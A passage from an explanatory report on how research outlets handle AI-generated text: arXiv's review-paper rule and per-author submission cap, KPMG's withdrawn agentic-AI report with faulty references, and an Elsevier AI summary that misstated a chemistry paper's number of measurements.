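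These findings are a strong objection to the rule as a way of reducing generated text. They are weaker evidence about whether the rule keeps out shallow reviews, because detectors do not measure depth. Elazar and Antoniak also had data only on papers that arXiv posted, so they could not count rejected submissions, which take up moderators' time.

Authors can also take a rejected review elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit such papers there. This helps someone with a good review and no publisher yet, but it also means that the rule moves some unreviewed papers to other sites, where AI search tools may still find them. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to encourage their authors to find other outlets, as its director, Cohen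 (2026), explains.

### The cap on individual submissions

Submissions to arXiv kept growing after the 2025 rule. The monthly number doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a limit on how much each person can submit, reports that the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

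Since 1 October 2026, each person has been limited to submitting two papers per calendar month and having three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). The limit applies in every subject. It covers rejected papers but not those a co-author submits, according to a summary on Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer (2026).

arXiv's reasoning is that the effort of writing a paper used to limit how many one person could produce, and moderators could deal with the few authors who went far beyond that. AI has removed this natural limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use advanced tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other authors' papers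 could wait days or weeks as a result.

The cap avoids two weaknesses of the earlier rule because it covers all kinds of paper and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a review or who wrote the text. But it is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits. Members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Four co-authors could submit eight papers a month. The cap also doesn't stop someone from submitting one empty review each month, and it delays a productive researcher who has three good papers ready.

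Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, because October is longer. Growth had averaged nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to show whether the cap slowed submissions, and the count does not measure quality, which could improve even if the total kept rising.

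arXiv had already tried other measures in 2026. In January it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the bans at such a scale. The same critic noted that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, and checking its quality is a different job.

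### KPMG's report on AI

These rules don't apply to companies that publish on their own websites. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which described how organisations around the world were using AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero published an analysis of the report's 45 references. Five accurately cited real sources, 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles, wrong authors or other false details, and 12 were too vague to identify.

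GPTZero then judged whether the 33 identifiable sources supported the claims attached to them. The table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the altered ones did. The numbers are small, and one of the accurate references may have been in the wrong place. Still, checking only titles and authors would have been a poor way to tell which claims were true.

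Many of the unsupported claims credited an organisation with AI agents that the cited source never mentioned. One source, a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company, did not mention AI at all. In another, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human employees. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and the tool supplied them whether or not they existed.

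GPTZero sells the checker it used, so it benefits from finding errors, but the organisations themselves confirmed some of the errors. The *Financial Times* asked four of them about the claims. According to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, the bank UBS called the claims "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called them "not accurate" and Transport for London called them "misleading". NHS Greater Manchester said that the claim about its hospitals did not really match the press release it seemed to come from.

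KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. A spokesperson told City AM that the firm takes accuracy seriously and expects staff to check AI output and verify sources independently. KPMG did not say that AI had written the report, and the system used and the extent of its use remain unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

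By then the report had been online for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of its claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations" in The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. Checking a chatbot's answer against the report would not reveal these errors.

### A publisher's summary of an author's paper

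Authors can also find a faulty summary attached to their own work. In September 2024 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, published a first paper as lead author in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity*. The paper examined radioactive particles left in the seabed by British atomic tests off Western Australia in the 1950s. The team collected 11 samples, divided ten into 50 smaller batches and analysed the eleventh as a control, for a total of 51 measurements.

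The following March, Williams-Hoffman found that the publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-generated questions and answers directly below the abstract. According to one answer, the study was based on three measurements. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that the AI had apparently confused the paper's methods with those of earlier research the paper cited.

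This error made a sound study look worthless, whereas many errors in generated summaries make a study look stronger than it is. Williams-Hoffman said a paper in the field with only three samples would deserve to be thrown out. The error appeared when the paper was new and other researchers were most likely to be deciding whether to read and cite it.

Getting the answer corrected took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling Williams-Hoffman. It said the questions and answers had been part of a short trial with human oversight. It also said it had labelled them as AI-generated, linked to the sources and encouraged readers to check them. Labels and links help careful readers, but someone who believed the study had three measurements would have had little reason to open the full paper. Readers could also reasonably expect a publisher to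 have checked text it placed beside an abstract.

Elsevier had not told Williams-Hoffman about the section, so the person best able to spot the error found it only by chance. Elsevier had also not provided an easy way to correct the section. A colleague who studies the effects of bushfires reported similar mistakes in an AI summary of another paper and never heard back from the journal's editors.
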